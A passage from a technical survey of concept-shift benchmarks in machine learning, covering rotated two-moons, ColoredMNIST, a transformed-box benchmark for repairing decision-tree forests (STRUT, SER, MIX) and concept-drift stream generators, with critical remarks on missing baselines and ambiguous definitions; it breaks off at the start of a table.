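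Astronomers have also moved inputs to repair a shift. In *Automatic Survey-Invariant Classification of Variable Stars*, Benavente, Protopapas and Pichara (2017) model the stars in each sky survey as a mixture of Gaussians. They use unlabelled stars to estimate a translation, rotation and scaling for each Gaussian. They then apply these transformations to the labelled stars from the old survey and train a new classifier on them.

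The repair assumes that a transformation that matches the inputs also labels them correctly. In the translated pair, moving every input by 1 reproduces the target inputs, but so does the mirror image T(x) = 1 − x, which swaps the two classes. Unlabelled inputs are therefore not enough to choose between the two transformations.

Rotated two-moons data combine concept shift and covariate shift. In the usual layout, each moon is a half circle of radius 1. The upper moon arches upwards, and the lower one sits to its right and opens upwards, so that one tip of each lies inside the other. A half turn about their common centre swaps the moons' positions, so P(X) is unchanged and every label is inverted. At other angles, many points land where the source has none. The table gives the error, on noiseless moons, of a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest source moon.

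| Rotation about the common centre | Error, counterclockwise | Error, clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 27% | 5% |
| 90° | 84% | 16% |
| 135° | 95% | 73% |
| 180° | 100% | 100% |

Rotating the moons by 90° in one direction causes few errors, but rotating them in the other makes the classifier wrong on most points. Another classifier with zero source error could have different error rates after rotation, because the source data do not determine the labels between and beyond the moons. A benchmark described only as "moons rotated by 90°" therefore omits the direction of rotation and the classifier used, both of which can change the result.

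### Combining transformations

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Domain Generalization*, built a suite that applies several transformations at once. In their moons data, each domain has 500 points per class. One unit of scaling enlarges the moons by 10%, and one unit of rotation turns them counterclockwise by 18°. In their digit data, each domain has 1,000 MNIST images, which are rotated by 18° per unit, recoloured between red and blue, and partly covered.

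The methods train on 50 randomly chosen domains and are tested on new ones. The moons test uses 150 new domains plus a fixed grid, and the digits test uses 50. The methods get no data from the test domains beforehand, but some receive a descriptor, a short list of numbers that gives each domain's scale and angle for the moons, or the strength of each of the three changes for the digits.

| Method | Uses the descriptor | Error on moons | Error on digits |
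|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | No | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary training with the descriptor as an extra input | Yes | 13.1% | 31.7% |
| Adversarial training with the descriptor (CIDA) | Yes | 14.2% | 27.4% |
| Method of Cai and colleagues | Yes | 3.2% | 9.5% |

All nine methods that ignored the descriptor had errors between 34.4% and 35.1% on the moons, although several were designed for distribution shift. This is probably because P_T(y|x) changes between domains. The same point can belong to the upper moon in one domain and the lower moon in another, so any rule that uses only the point must misclassify it in one of them.

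With digits, by contrast, rotation and colour are usually visible in the image, and a tilted 4 is still a 4, so one classifier could in principle handle every domain (apart from cases such as a 6 turned into a 9). Consistent with this, adding the descriptor to ordinary training left the error on digits almost unchanged. The large gap that remains between ordinary training and the best method must then have a cause other than conflicting labels.

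Cai and colleagues fit a separate set of classifier parameters for each training domain and learn how those parameters change with the descriptor. For a new domain, they start from the nearest training domain and apply the learned change. They write the change as a matrix exponential, which naturally describes operations such as rotation and scaling that build up in small steps. Replacing the exponential with an ordinary neural network raised the error on the moons from 3.2% to 13.3%. Keeping the learned matrices but leaving out the exponential raised the error to 34.8%.

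The benchmark suits the method unusually well because rotation and scaling have exactly the structure the method assumes. Exact descriptors also matter. When Cai and colleagues added five random numbers to the moons descriptor, a version of the method that could not filter out irrelevant numbers had an error above 30%.

### ColoredMNIST

The most widely used benchmark of this kind changes neither the shape of the digits nor the boundary between them. It changes the relation between colour and label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, constructed ColoredMNIST in four steps:

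1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Draw a colour code that equals the final label, except that it flips with probability 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Shape thus agrees with the final label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour agrees with it 90% and 80% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. (*Fishr*, a 2021 paper on another training method, describes the 90% as the chance that a digit of a certain colour is in 5–9. Because of the label noise, that chance is only 70%.)

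*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which allows exact calculation. The table assumes two equally large training environments and equally common digit groups.

| Image | Share of training images | Share of test images | Chance of label 1, training | Chance of label 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9, red | 33.75% | 15% | 94% | 25% |
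| 5–9, green | 16.25% | 35% | 35% | 96% |
| 0–4, red | 16.25% | 35% | 65% | 4% |
| 0–4, green | 33.75% | 15% | 6% | 75% |

In training, the best answer follows colour in every row, even when shape suggests the other label, and is right 85% of the time. In the test, the best answer in every row is reversed, so a classifier that follows colour is right only 10% of the time, while one that does the opposite is right 90% of the time. More training images would not help, because following colour is the best rule for the training data.

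ColoredMNIST has concept shift, since P(Y|X) changes for every kind of image, but it is not pure concept shift because the mix of images changes too. Red 5–9s and green 0–4s make up 67.5% of training images but only 30% of test images, so the change could be detected from unlabelled test images. A classifier that used only shape would face no shift. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2019) uses that name for cases where P(Y|X) changes but P(Y|φ(X)) stays the same for some representation φ. In ColoredMNIST, φ keeps the shape and discards the colour.

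The label noise makes this a concept shift. Without it, shape would determine the label in every environment, colour would add no information, and the same change in colours would be a covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds a covariate-shift version by pairing digits with random colours and then selecting matching and non-matching pairs at different rates. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, as in the original, but P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. The agreement rates alone therefore do not show which kind of shift a dataset contains.

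### How methods fare on ColoredMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the benchmark for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in all training environments. Shape meets this requirement, but colour does not, because its agreement with the label differs between the two training environments.

Most methods still fail when the test environment reverses the correlation. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) report accuracies of around 10% for ordinary training, IRM and four other established methods, which is what using colour alone would give. Their method reached 76%, about the same as using shape alone. It starts from a fixed pretrained representation and assumes that the input and some unobserved variable together determine the label in the same way in every domain. It then trains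 a learner against an adversary that searches for the worst target distribution consistent with this assumption.

The way researchers choose each method's settings can explain part of the failure. In DomainBed, the collection of tasks from which these comparisons come, they commonly choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and Chen and Xia do the same. On such data, a model that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows shape scores 75%, so researchers would discard the shape model even if a method produced it under some setting.

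Average accuracy can hide the failure. When the environment with 80% agreement is held out for testing, colour agrees with the label half of the time in the pooled training data (90% in one environment and 10% in the other), so it doesn't help ordinary training predict the label. When the 90% environment is held out, colour agrees 45% of the time, which is too weak a signal to override shape. Ordinary training should score about 75% in both of these cases and 10% when the 10% environment is held out, for an average of 53%. That average is close to chance, although the classifier is either fairly accurate or almost completely wrong, depending on the test environment.

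Later variants change what a method can learn from the training data. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a single training environment with a colour flip rate of 10% and tests at 90%. With only one environment, a method cannot learn from the data that colour is less stable than shape, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) arranges environments in a grid, with rotation changing in steps of 45° along one axis and the colour flip rate in steps of 0.1 along the other, so that either can be varied while the other stays fixed.

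A classifier that ignores colour loses useful information when colour directly affects the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version with such an effect, the size of which differs between environments. The paper measures how far each method falls short of the best possible accuracy in each environment. Its own method, NGMM, came closest in all of them, whether colour affected the label or was only correlated with it.

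### Settings to fix and report

Benchmarks with the same name can differ in ways that change the result. A designer should fix and report at least the following:

- P(X) in both domains, and whether the learner receives the original or the transformed inputs. Transformations can also leave accidental clues. Rotating a photograph creates black corners whose size gives away the angle, and for this reason Sahoo and colleagues did not test rotation on natural images.
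- The class balance in both domains. In one toy dataset, Bouvier and colleagues reverse one feature's relation to the label, change the other feature's distribution and raise the positive share from 50% to 80%. A fall in accuracy on such data could come from any of the three.
- The label noise, which limits the best achievable accuracy and, in ColoredMNIST, decides whether colour or shape is the better guide.
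- The severity, stated as the share of inputs whose correct label changes or that cross the old boundary, as well as in degrees or units. If the transformation varies from case to case, its spread belongs here too.
- The error of a source-only classifier, which shows how much damage the shift does before any adaptation.
- The error of a target-only classifier, with the number of labels it used. Trained on plenty of target data, it shows what is achievable. Trained on the few target labels that an adaptation method also receives, it shows whether the source data helped at all.

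A synthetic regression benchmark shows why the first and last of these matter. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025), in *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*, generate responses from a function f of five inputs. For the target, they alter some of f's coefficients and pass the inputs through a nonlinear warp g, so the response is f(g(x)) plus noise. They describe the warp as a change in the input distribution, which is correct if the model receives g(x). If the model receives x, the warp is part of the rule relating inputs to responses, P(X) is unchanged, and the benchmark is a pure concept shift. Their formula is consistent with either reading.

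One study compared three strategies, using 75 to 500 target examples for training. With 75, a network trained only on the target had an average relative error of 9.6%. A network pretrained on 5,000 source examples and then fine-tuned on the target had an error of 9.2%, a difference within the uncertainty of the two figures. The study's own method, which also aligns the two domains before fine-tuning, had an error of 6.7%. With 500 examples, the three errors were 4.0%, 3.5% and 2.8%. The fine-tuned network's improvement from 9.2% to 3.5% is not by itself evidence of successful transfer, because the network trained only on the target improved almost as much.

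## The transformed-box benchmark and the repair of decision trees

The random boxes used earlier to calculate errors come from a benchmark for repairing classifiers. Segev and colleagues wanted to know how well a few labelled target cases can repair a trained classifier when its original training data are no longer available, a setting they call model transfer. The question arose in a project with a company that detects fraud in online banking. The company had trained a model on data from several banks but could not share those data with new clients because of secrecy rules. Many clients could not share their data either. A new client could receive only the model and would have to adapt it to its own fraud cases.

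The classifiers are random forests. Each decision tree in a forest tests an input at a series of nodes, for example by checking whether x₁ is below 0.4. The result at each node sends the input down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. To describe a three-dimensional box, a tree needs up to six thresholds, one for each face. A repair can change the thresholds, the leaf labels, or the arrangement of the tests.

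### Eleven transformations

In every trial, the inputs are uniform on a three-dimensional unit cube. Except in the sine task, the concept is built from random boxes that each fill 25% of the cube. Segev and colleagues trained a forest on 320 labelled source cases, repaired it with 64 labelled target cases and tested it on 10,000 random target points. They ran 1,000 trials for each transformation and averaged the errors.

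- **Mixture:** the source labels are a 50–50 mixture of two boxes, and the target uses only one of them. This tests whether a method can sharpen a blurred rule.
- **Inversion:** points outside the source box become positive. The old boundary is still useful, but the labels on either side of it are wrong.
- **Displacement:** the box moves a random distance along each axis and stays inside the cube. Its shape stays the same, but all of its thresholds can change.
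- **Expansion:** the box doubles in volume, so the old rule is too narrow.
- **Shrinkage:** the box halves in volume, so the old rule is too broad.
- **Axis swap:** two of the three coordinates trade places in the rule. This tests whether a method can cope with features that have exchanged roles.
- **Noisy target:** the box stays where it is, but each target label flips with probability 25%. A method can do harm here by "repairing" a rule that was already right.
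- **Noisy source:** the source labels flip with probability 25% and the target labels are clean. The source trees have fitted noise that the repair has to remove.
- **Rotation:** the box turns by a random angle about a random axis. Its faces become slanted, and a tree whose questions each use one feature can only approximate them with steps.
- **Fish-eye:** each point of the box moves along the line from the origin, its distance divided by the largest distance that the cube allows in that direction. Flat faces become curved.
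- **Sine boundary:** there is no box. Source points are positive if x₃ > 0.5 + 0.05 sin(4π(x₁ + x₂)), a gentle wave. The target wave has a random amplitude of up to 0.5 and a wavelength between half the original and the original, so it can have finer detail.

### Growing and pruning branches

Structure expansion/reduction (SER) changes the arrangement of the tree in three steps:

1. Send the labelled target cases down the source tree and record which of them reach each node.
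2. At every leaf, grow a new subtree from the target cases that reach it.
3. Work upwards from the bottom. At each node, count the errors that the subtree below it makes on the node's target cases, and the errors that a single leaf with the majority label would make. If the single leaf makes fewer, replace the subtree with it.

Growing before pruning keeps the new tree close to the old one. A path from the root to a leaf is a rule, such as "x₁ is above 0.4 and below 0.7". After SER, every rule is an old rule with conditions either added or removed from the end. If pruning came first, SER could cut a rule short and then extend it with different conditions, and the new rule might have little in common with the old one.

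As written, step 3 would almost never prune anything. Trees in a random forest usually grow until every leaf contains a single class. Such a subtree makes no errors on the target cases that built it, so a single leaf cannot make fewer. A working version would have to stop growing subtrees earlier or prune when the leaf and the subtree make the same number of errors, and the published pseudo-code specifies neither.

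### Refitting thresholds

Structure transfer (STRUT) keeps the order of the questions and the feature each one uses, but discards the thresholds. It works from the top down and picks a new threshold at each node using the target cases that reach it. If no target case reaches a node, STRUT prunes the branch there. It also uses the target cases to label the leaves.

With 64 target cases, many nodes see only a handful of them, so STRUT limits its choice of threshold with two criteria. Information gain measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. Divergence gain measures how closely the split resembles the one that the node made on source data:

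DG = 1 − (|S_L|/|S|) JSD(Q′_L, Q_L) − (|S_R|/|S|) JSD(Q′_R, Q_R)

Q_L and Q_R are the class proportions among the source cases that the node sent left and right, respectively. The candidate threshold divides the target cases S into S_L and S_R, whose class proportions are Q′_L and Q′_R. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the square of the distance used in the bound of Zhao and colleagues. It is zero for identical proportions, so DG is 1 when both sides match the source exactly.

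Among the thresholds where information gain has a local peak, STRUT chooses the one with the highest DG. It then repeats the search with Q_L and Q_R exchanged. If this gives a higher DG, STRUT uses the new threshold and swaps the node's two branches. The swap is for features whose meaning has reversed, for example because fraudsters have switched from large transactions to small ones.

An example with a single feature shows why Segev and colleagues use both criteria. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Positive cases lie between 0.4 and 0.7 in the source and between 0.3 and 0.6 in the target. Applying the source classifier unchanged to the target gives an error of 20%, half from missed positives between 0.3 and 0.4 and half from false positives between 0.6 and 0.7.

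The source tree first tests whether x is below 0.4. If it is, the tree predicts negative. If not, it tests whether x is below 0.7. On target data, the threshold with the highest information gain is 0.6, because every input above it is negative. But if the first test becomes "x < 0.6", the inputs that pass it go to a leaf, which can hold only one label, and half of them are positive. Refitting by information gain alone therefore gives an error of 30%, which is higher than the error of the unchanged source tree.

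Information gain also has a local peak at 0.3. In the source, all inputs on the lower side of the top question were negative, and half of those on the upper side were positive. A threshold of 0.3 nearly reproduces this split, with no positives below it and 43% positives above it, and has a DG of 0.997. A threshold of 0.6 has a DG of 0.69. With 0.3 at the top, the next question uses a threshold of 0.6, and the tree makes no errors.

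(The published algorithm would in fact choose a different tree. The interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is the mirror image of the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 with the branches swapped has a DG of exactly 1. That tree also makes no errors.)

Divergence gain alone fails on another of the paper's examples. All source cases are positive except those between 0.5 and 0.75, and in the target the negative range moves to between 0.6 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 at the top of the tree gives the same class shares on each side in the target as in the source, so divergence gain leaves it unchanged. The repaired tree then mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.6, an error of 10%. The full algorithm rules out that threshold because information gain has no peak at 0.5.

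SER can also solve the displaced interval. It adds a threshold of 0.3 inside the leaf below 0.4 and one of 0.6 inside the leaf between 0.4 and 0.7. But the old thresholds stay in the tree and divide the target cases into smaller groups, so SER has to learn each new threshold from the cases in a single group.

A third method, MIX, pools the trees from both repaired forests and takes a majority vote.

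### Results on the boxes

Segev and colleagues report the three columns on the right of the table below. They give no errors before repair, so the "before repair" column was calculated for this report, for a classifier that has learned the source concept perfectly. For displacement, axis swap and mixture, the calculation assumes that the boxes are cubes and are equally likely to be anywhere they fit. For expansion and shrinkage, it assumes that one box lies inside the other.

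| Transformation | Before repair (calculated) | STRUT | SER | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 12% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Inversion | 100% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Displacement | 24% | 6.1% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Expansion | 25% | 10.7% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Shrinkage | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Axis swap | 17% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 8.9% |
| Noisy target | 0% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Noisy source | 0% | 18.8% | 6.6% | 8.2% |
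| Rotation | Depends on the pivot | 19.2% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Fish-eye | Depends on the inputs | 18.5% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| Sine boundary | 16% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 13.8% |

The amount of damage a shift does is a poor predictor of how hard it is to repair. Inversion does the most damage but is among the easiest to repair, because relabelling the leaves is enough. The forest probably already had much of the remaining 6% error on the source. The sine boundary does less damage than displacement, but the best of the three methods lowers the error only from about 16% to 13.3%. A target wave with a larger amplitude needs many new steps in the tree, and 64 cases are too few to locate them all.

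STRUT does best when the target concept is still a box with faces parallel to the axes. After a displacement or an axis swap, the new box can be represented by keeping the feature tested at each node of the tree and changing the thresholds. SER has to find the new faces separately inside each old leaf, which is probably why its error after a displacement is twice STRUT's.

Rotation reverses the order, with 13.4% for SER and 19.2% for STRUT. A slanted face needs more steps than the old tree has questions, and STRUT cannot add questions. A noisy source causes a similar problem, because trees that have fitted noise contain many useless questions, and STRUT has to keep every one that target cases still reach.

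SER has a much lower error rate when the box shrinks (3.7%) than when it expands (15.4%). When a box shrinks within its old limits, everything outside is still negative, and SER only has to refine the leaves inside. When a box expands, the new positive cases are spread over many outside leaves, each with few target cases. The two target tasks also differ in difficulty regardless of the shift, because a cube that fills half of the unit cube has 2.5 times the surface area of one that fills an eighth, so a learner has more boundary to approximate.

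Pooling the forests is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect. MIX has or ties for the lowest error in four of the eleven rows and is never the worst. Segev and colleagues add that when MIX comes second, its error is much closer to the better method's than to the average of the two. This is true for displacement and both kinds of noise, but for rotation, the fish-eye and the sine boundary, MIX's error is within 0.1 points of the average.

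Segev and colleagues attribute the success of MIX to the diversity of its trees, which make different mistakes and so outvote each other's errors. In the mixture task, single trees were wrong about 15% of the time after SER and 17% after STRUT, far more often than the forests. To explain why pooling helps further, they calculate a bound on the forest's error of 14% for STRUT, 13% for SER and 7% for MIX. The bound assumes that the trees' errors are not positively correlated, which is a strong assumption for trees that all descend from one source forest and learn from the same 64 cases.

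### Missing baselines and ambiguous definitions

The box results include neither a source-only nor a target-only baseline. The calculated column partly replaces the source-only baseline, although a forest trained on 320 cases would not learn the source concept perfectly. The target-only baseline cannot be calculated and would have to be measured. In four of the tasks (mixture, displacement, axis swap and noisy source), the target is a random box with 64 clean labels, so a forest trained on those 64 cases alone would have about the same error in all four. The repaired forests' errors in these tasks range from 5.5% to 18.8%. If the target-only error lies within that range, starting from the source model did harm wherever the repaired forest's error is higher.

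Suppose the source box runs from α_i to β_i along each axis i. Under inversion, a target point is positive if x_i < α_i or x_i > β_i, for i = 0, 1, 2, but the definition leaves unclear whether this must hold for at least one axis or for all three.

If one axis is enough, the target region is everything outside the box, and a perfect source classifier has an error of 100%. If all three are required, the region is only the pieces in the corners of the cube. For a source cube of volume 0.25, these pieces fill 5.1% of the inputs, and the source-only error is about 30%. A classifier that always predicts "negative" would then have an error of only 5.1%, or less if the box had the same volume but another shape. All three repairs would have a higher error than that, so the full inversion is the more plausible reading.

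In the noisy-target task, no classifier can have an error below 25% on the noisy labels, but all three reported errors are lower, so the test labels must be clean. A source-only forest would then face no shift, since it learned the same box from five times as many cases, all correctly labelled. It would almost certainly have beaten SER's 14.9%, so the best repair for this shift is to leave the source model unchanged. STRUT's 23.4% is close to the 25% error from always predicting "negative".

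The definition doesn't say which point the box rotates about. If the box rotates about the origin, which is a corner of the unit cube, it can leave the cube altogether. A half turn about one of the cube's edges through the origin moves every box out of the cube, so no target input is positive. The share of positive cases can therefore be anything up to 25%, and an error of 13.4% is hard to judge without knowing that share.

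The fish-eye transformation has a similar gap. It squeezes the cube into an eighth of a ball, with a volume of 0.52. If the inputs stay uniform, as the protocol specifies, an average box holds at most about 13% of them, and always answering "negative" would beat all three methods. If the inputs move with their labels instead, the positive share stays at 25% and the methods did learn something, but the input distribution also changes, so this is no longer pure concept shift. The descriptions of the mixture task also differ, with "slightly shifted" boxes in the main text and two independent random boxes in the appendix.

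### Inverted colours, blurred digits, and sixes for nines

Segev and colleagues also tested the methods on images, this time with both baselines. In the colour-inversion task, the source is 2,000 MNIST digits with inverted colours and the target is ordinary digits. In the resolution task, the source images are blurred by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and the target images are sharp. Both tasks use target samples of 20, 100 and 200 images, which are 1%, 5% and 10% of the source size. The last task uses another set of handwritten digits, with 6 as the positive class in the source and 9 in the target.

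"Relabelled" in the table means that the forest keeps all of its questions and only updates the labels at its leaves.

| Task and target sample | Source-only | Target-only | Relabelled | STRUT | SER | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion, 1% | 98.7% | 54.2% | 54.8% | 41.8% | 58.5% | 44.1% |
| Colour inversion, 5% | 98.7% | 28.2% | 36.4% | 21.2% | 36.5% | 22.2% |
| Colour inversion, 10% | 98.7% | 20.5% | 30.7% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
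| Resolution, 1% | 32.7% | 54.2% | 44.6% | 48.2% | 37.2% | 38.5% |
| Resolution, 5% | 32.7% | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Resolution, 10% | 32.7% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| 6 becomes 9, 5% | 19.9% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The source-only forest's error of 98.7% is worse than the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Unlike in the two-class box task, reversing its answers would not help, because knowing that a digit is not a 3 leaves nine other possibilities. STRUT can still repair much of the damage. Inverting the colours turns a pixel value p into 1 − p, so a split that tests whether a pixel is below a threshold t needs the new threshold 1 − t and swapped branches. STRUT's swap can make this change. SER has no such operation, and at every sample size it did worse than a forest trained only on the target images.

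Colour inversion changes the images, so it is not a pure concept shift, and inverting them back would solve the problem. The 98.7% measures how poorly a forest classifies inputs unlike its training data, whereas a person could read the digits either way.

The task with 6 and 9 resembles the box benchmark much more closely. Segev and colleagues chose these digits because each looks like the other when turned upside down, but the source-only error suggests that they did not rotate any images. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, so if only the labels change, every 6 and 9 changes label and D is about 20%. The source-only forest's error was close to this, at 19.9%.

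Relabelling the leaves fails here. A tree trained to pick out 6s need not separate 9s from the other eight digits. In leaves where they are mixed, the 9s are outnumbered, so the relabelled forest seems to classify everything, including every 9, as negative, which would explain its error of exactly 10.0%. SER can grow new branches to find the 9s, but its error of 2.9% is indistinguishable from the 3.0% of a target-only forest (both ± 0.2), so the old model gave no measurable benefit. MIX and STRUT, with errors of 3.8% and 5.4%, did worse than the target-only forest.

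In the resolution task, repair with too few labels made the model worse. With 20 target images, MIX had an error of 38.5%, compared with 32.7% for the unmodified source forest. With 100 images, its error fell to 21.8%, below both baselines.

### Other datasets and competing methods

The remaining tasks use data with less controlled differences: mushrooms of different species, letters in different fonts, white and red wine, digits from MNIST and the US post office, landmines under foliage and on bare ground, product photos and webcam images, and six people wearing motion sensors. In most of these tasks, the target sample was 5% of the target data.

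MIX matched or beat the target-only forest in every task except the one with 6 and 9. The gain was large for webcam images after training on Amazon product photos (64.6% error against 74.6%), moderate for letters (16.7% against 19.3%) and tiny for wine (45.0% against 45.5%). MIX also outperformed the source-only forest with two exceptions, although Segev and colleagues write that it always did. The exceptions were the resolution task with 20 images and the Amazon-to-webcam task, where the source-only forest had an error of 62.2%.

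Their comparison with Adaptive SVM, an older method that adjusts a support vector machine towards the target data, is weak evidence of how well that method works. Adaptive SVM had errors of 90–92% on both MNIST tasks, no better than guessing, even though an unadapted forest classified two thirds of the digits correctly in the resolution task. Errors this high suggest a problem with the settings or the implementation.

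A fairer test compares MIX with methods that keep the source data and train on both domains together. One of these, often called "frustratingly easy" domain adaptation, gives the learner shared and domain-specific copies of each feature. Another, Mixed-Entropy, builds trees using a weighted information gain from source and target cases. Neither differed significantly from MIX overall, although MIX did not reuse the source data during adaptation. On colour inversion with 100 target images, their errors were 28.2% and 27.1%, about the same as the target-only forest's 28.2%, while MIX's was 22.2%. When the shift reverses what a feature means, the source examples may be less useful than a source-trained tree whose branches can be swapped.

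### Later methods for transferring trees

The algorithms have seen more later use than the boxes. ADAPT, a Python library for domain adaptation, offers both SER and STRUT for decision trees, but by default it only relabels the leaves. In the example in its documentation, relabelling with two target cases raises a tree's accuracy on toy data from 62% to 92%. Relabelling alone can fail, as in the task with 6 and 9, because new labels cannot create a distinction that the old tree never made.

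*Adapted Tree Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied threshold refitting to boosted trees, which add up the scores of many trees, each built to correct the ones before it. Fang, Chen and colleagues worked on card fraud for the payment company Alipay. The source data came from one country and contained 1,872 known frauds in about 1.2 million transactions. The target data came from four countries and contained 1,002 frauds in 3.7 million transactions. They included 30% of the target data in training.

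The repair method recalculates the thresholds and leaf scores of the source trees on target data, then trains further trees. Pruning branches that had too few target cases worked badly because it left only 15 nodes in the example tree. Multiplying their old scores by 0.1 worked better because it kept some of the source pattern without letting it dominate.

Fang and colleagues measured the share of all frauds that fell among the 0.01% of transactions with the highest scores. A model trained only on target data caught 16.1% of frauds by this measure. Adding new trees to the unrevised source trees raised this to 17.7%, and the best revised model reached 18.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the source trees, and revising them caught only about two more of the roughly 700 frauds in the test data. Fang and colleagues also concluded from the leaf scores that the labelling rule had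 changed little between countries, so the experiment is a weak test of repair after concept shift. They report a gain of 26.7% on the same measure in a live fraud-detection system but don't say which model they used as the baseline.

Fraud also shows why relabelling leaves from a small sample can fail. If 2% of target cases are positive, a random sample of 64 contains none of them 27% of the time. Every leaf labelled from such a sample becomes negative, and the repaired forest loses what it learned about fraud from the source. Minvielle, Atiq and colleagues (2019) studied this setting in *Transfer Learning on Decision Tree with Class Imbalance*. It also matters for Atiq's thesis on floor sensors in nursing homes, *Elderly monitoring using decision trees under domain shifts and computational resource constraints*. In *Geometric Heuristics for Transfer Learning in Decision Trees*, Chaubal,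 Rzepecki and colleagues work on network faults and look for ways to make a tree find more of the positive cases without raising too many false alarms.

How much of a tree to change depends on how many target labels are available. *Node-Adapt, Path-Adapt and Tree-Adapt* (2016) compares three ways of adapting a forest without its source data. It predicts that node-by-node adaptation will suffer most from small samples, because each node then has too few cases and errors pass down the tree. Path-Adapt fits fewer parameters and uses all the target cases to fit them. The paper reports three baselines that the box results lack: a forest trained only on source data, one trained on the same few target cases, and one trained on all the target data.

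*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) goes further in the same direction by using target patients to update only the leaf values of boosted trees. It keeps every question and threshold, on the grounds that a leaf value takes fewer cases to estimate than a threshold. A leaf that no target patient reaches keeps its old value, whereas STRUT would prune it. With plenty of target data, a model trained from scratch should eventually perform better, according to the paper.

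None of this explains in general how many target cases a repair needs. Segev and colleagues say that they offer no theory of it. Li and Paul (2025), in *Transfer Learning with Distance Covariance for Random Forest*, provide an error bound for a different method that leaves the source forest untouched and adds a correction:

1. Predict the target responses with the source forest and calculate the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.
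2. On one half of the target data, measure how strongly each feature is related to the residuals, using distance covariance, which also picks up nonlinear relations.
3. On the other half, train a new forest to predict the residuals, splitting more often on the features with the strongest relation.
4. Add the two forests' predictions.

The bound applies to numerical responses and a simplified forest that always splits at the midpoint. Like the box benchmark, it assumes uniform inputs on a unit cube. It also assumes that the source and target functions have no jumps and that their difference depends on only a few of the features. Boxes violate both conditions. Their labels jump from 0 to 1 at every face, and the difference depends on all three coordinates even if a box moves along one axis, because the labels change only where the other two coordinates also fall within the box. Li and Paul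 applied the method to data on more than 200,000 intensive-care patients and report that learning from large hospitals improved mortality predictions in small ones.

Jocteur, Maume-Deschamps and Ribereau (2026), in *Transfer learning for causal forests*, also learn a correction, for forests that estimate how much a treatment helps different patients. They assume a pure concept shift. Their method predicts the difference between target and source outcomes, adds it to the source outcomes, and trains a final forest on the corrected source data together with the target data. Unlike Li and Paul's method, which needs only the source forest, theirs needs the source data, so the fraud company's clients could not use it.

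Like the linear adjustment described earlier, these corrections work best when the difference between the concepts is simple, which it is not when a box is inverted. If f_S(x) is 1 inside the old box and 0 outside, inverting it requires adding 1 − 2f_S(x), which changes value at the same six faces as the box. A second forest would have to learn that box again from the target sample, while relabelling the leaves would keep the old boundary.

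## Benchmarks in which the boundary moves over time

The box benchmark has one source, one target and a single change between them. A fraud model in daily use, by contrast, receives a stream of cases, and the labelling rule may change at any time, more than once. To test learners under concept drift, researchers use artificial streams from programs called generators. A generator draws inputs, labels them with one concept, and later switches to another. The concepts differ by the displacements, rotations, scalings and inversions described earlier, but the designer must also choose when the switches happen.

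### Schedules

Four schedules are common:

- **Abrupt:** from one example to the next, every label follows the new concept.
- **Gradual:** for a while, some examples follow the old concept and others the new one, and the share of new ones rises.
- **Incremental:** the concept passes through intermediate versions, as when a boundary turns slightly with every example.
- **Recurring:** an old concept comes back.

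The severity of a change is the disagreement mass D between the old concept and the new. Its speed is the number of examples the transition takes. Severity and speed are independent, but researchers often conflate them. In *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, Ho and Wechsler (2012) generated streams of 100,000 points in which a linear boundary jumps to a new random angle after every 1,000 points. In one two-feature stream, the boundary can take any direction. In another, it stays within 60° of a fixed direction, and they label these changes "gradual", although they are just as sudden. The average turn is 40° instead of 90°, so a change relabels about 22% of inputs instead of 50%. Their detector missed more of the restricted changes, which is evidence about the effect of severity, since speed was the same in both streams.

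During a gradual transition, no classifier that uses only the input can be perfect. If a share p of examples already follows the new concept, an input in the disagreement region has its new label with probability p. The lowest possible error is then D × min(p, 1 − p), where D is the probability that an input falls in that region. Halfway through a full reversal, every input is equally likely to have its old or new label, so the lowest possible error is 50%.

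*Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble based on Region Drift Disagreement for Concept Drift Adaptation* (2020) builds its gradual changes differently, by alternating blocks of 50 new and 50 old examples over 500 examples. Each gradual change therefore consists of eleven abrupt ones, and a learner that adapted within a few examples could beat the formula.

### The main generators

The table gives the usual rules. Its last column assumes noise-free labels and, for CIRCLES, inputs spread evenly over a unit square.

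| Generator | Rule for the positive class | What changes | Severity of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
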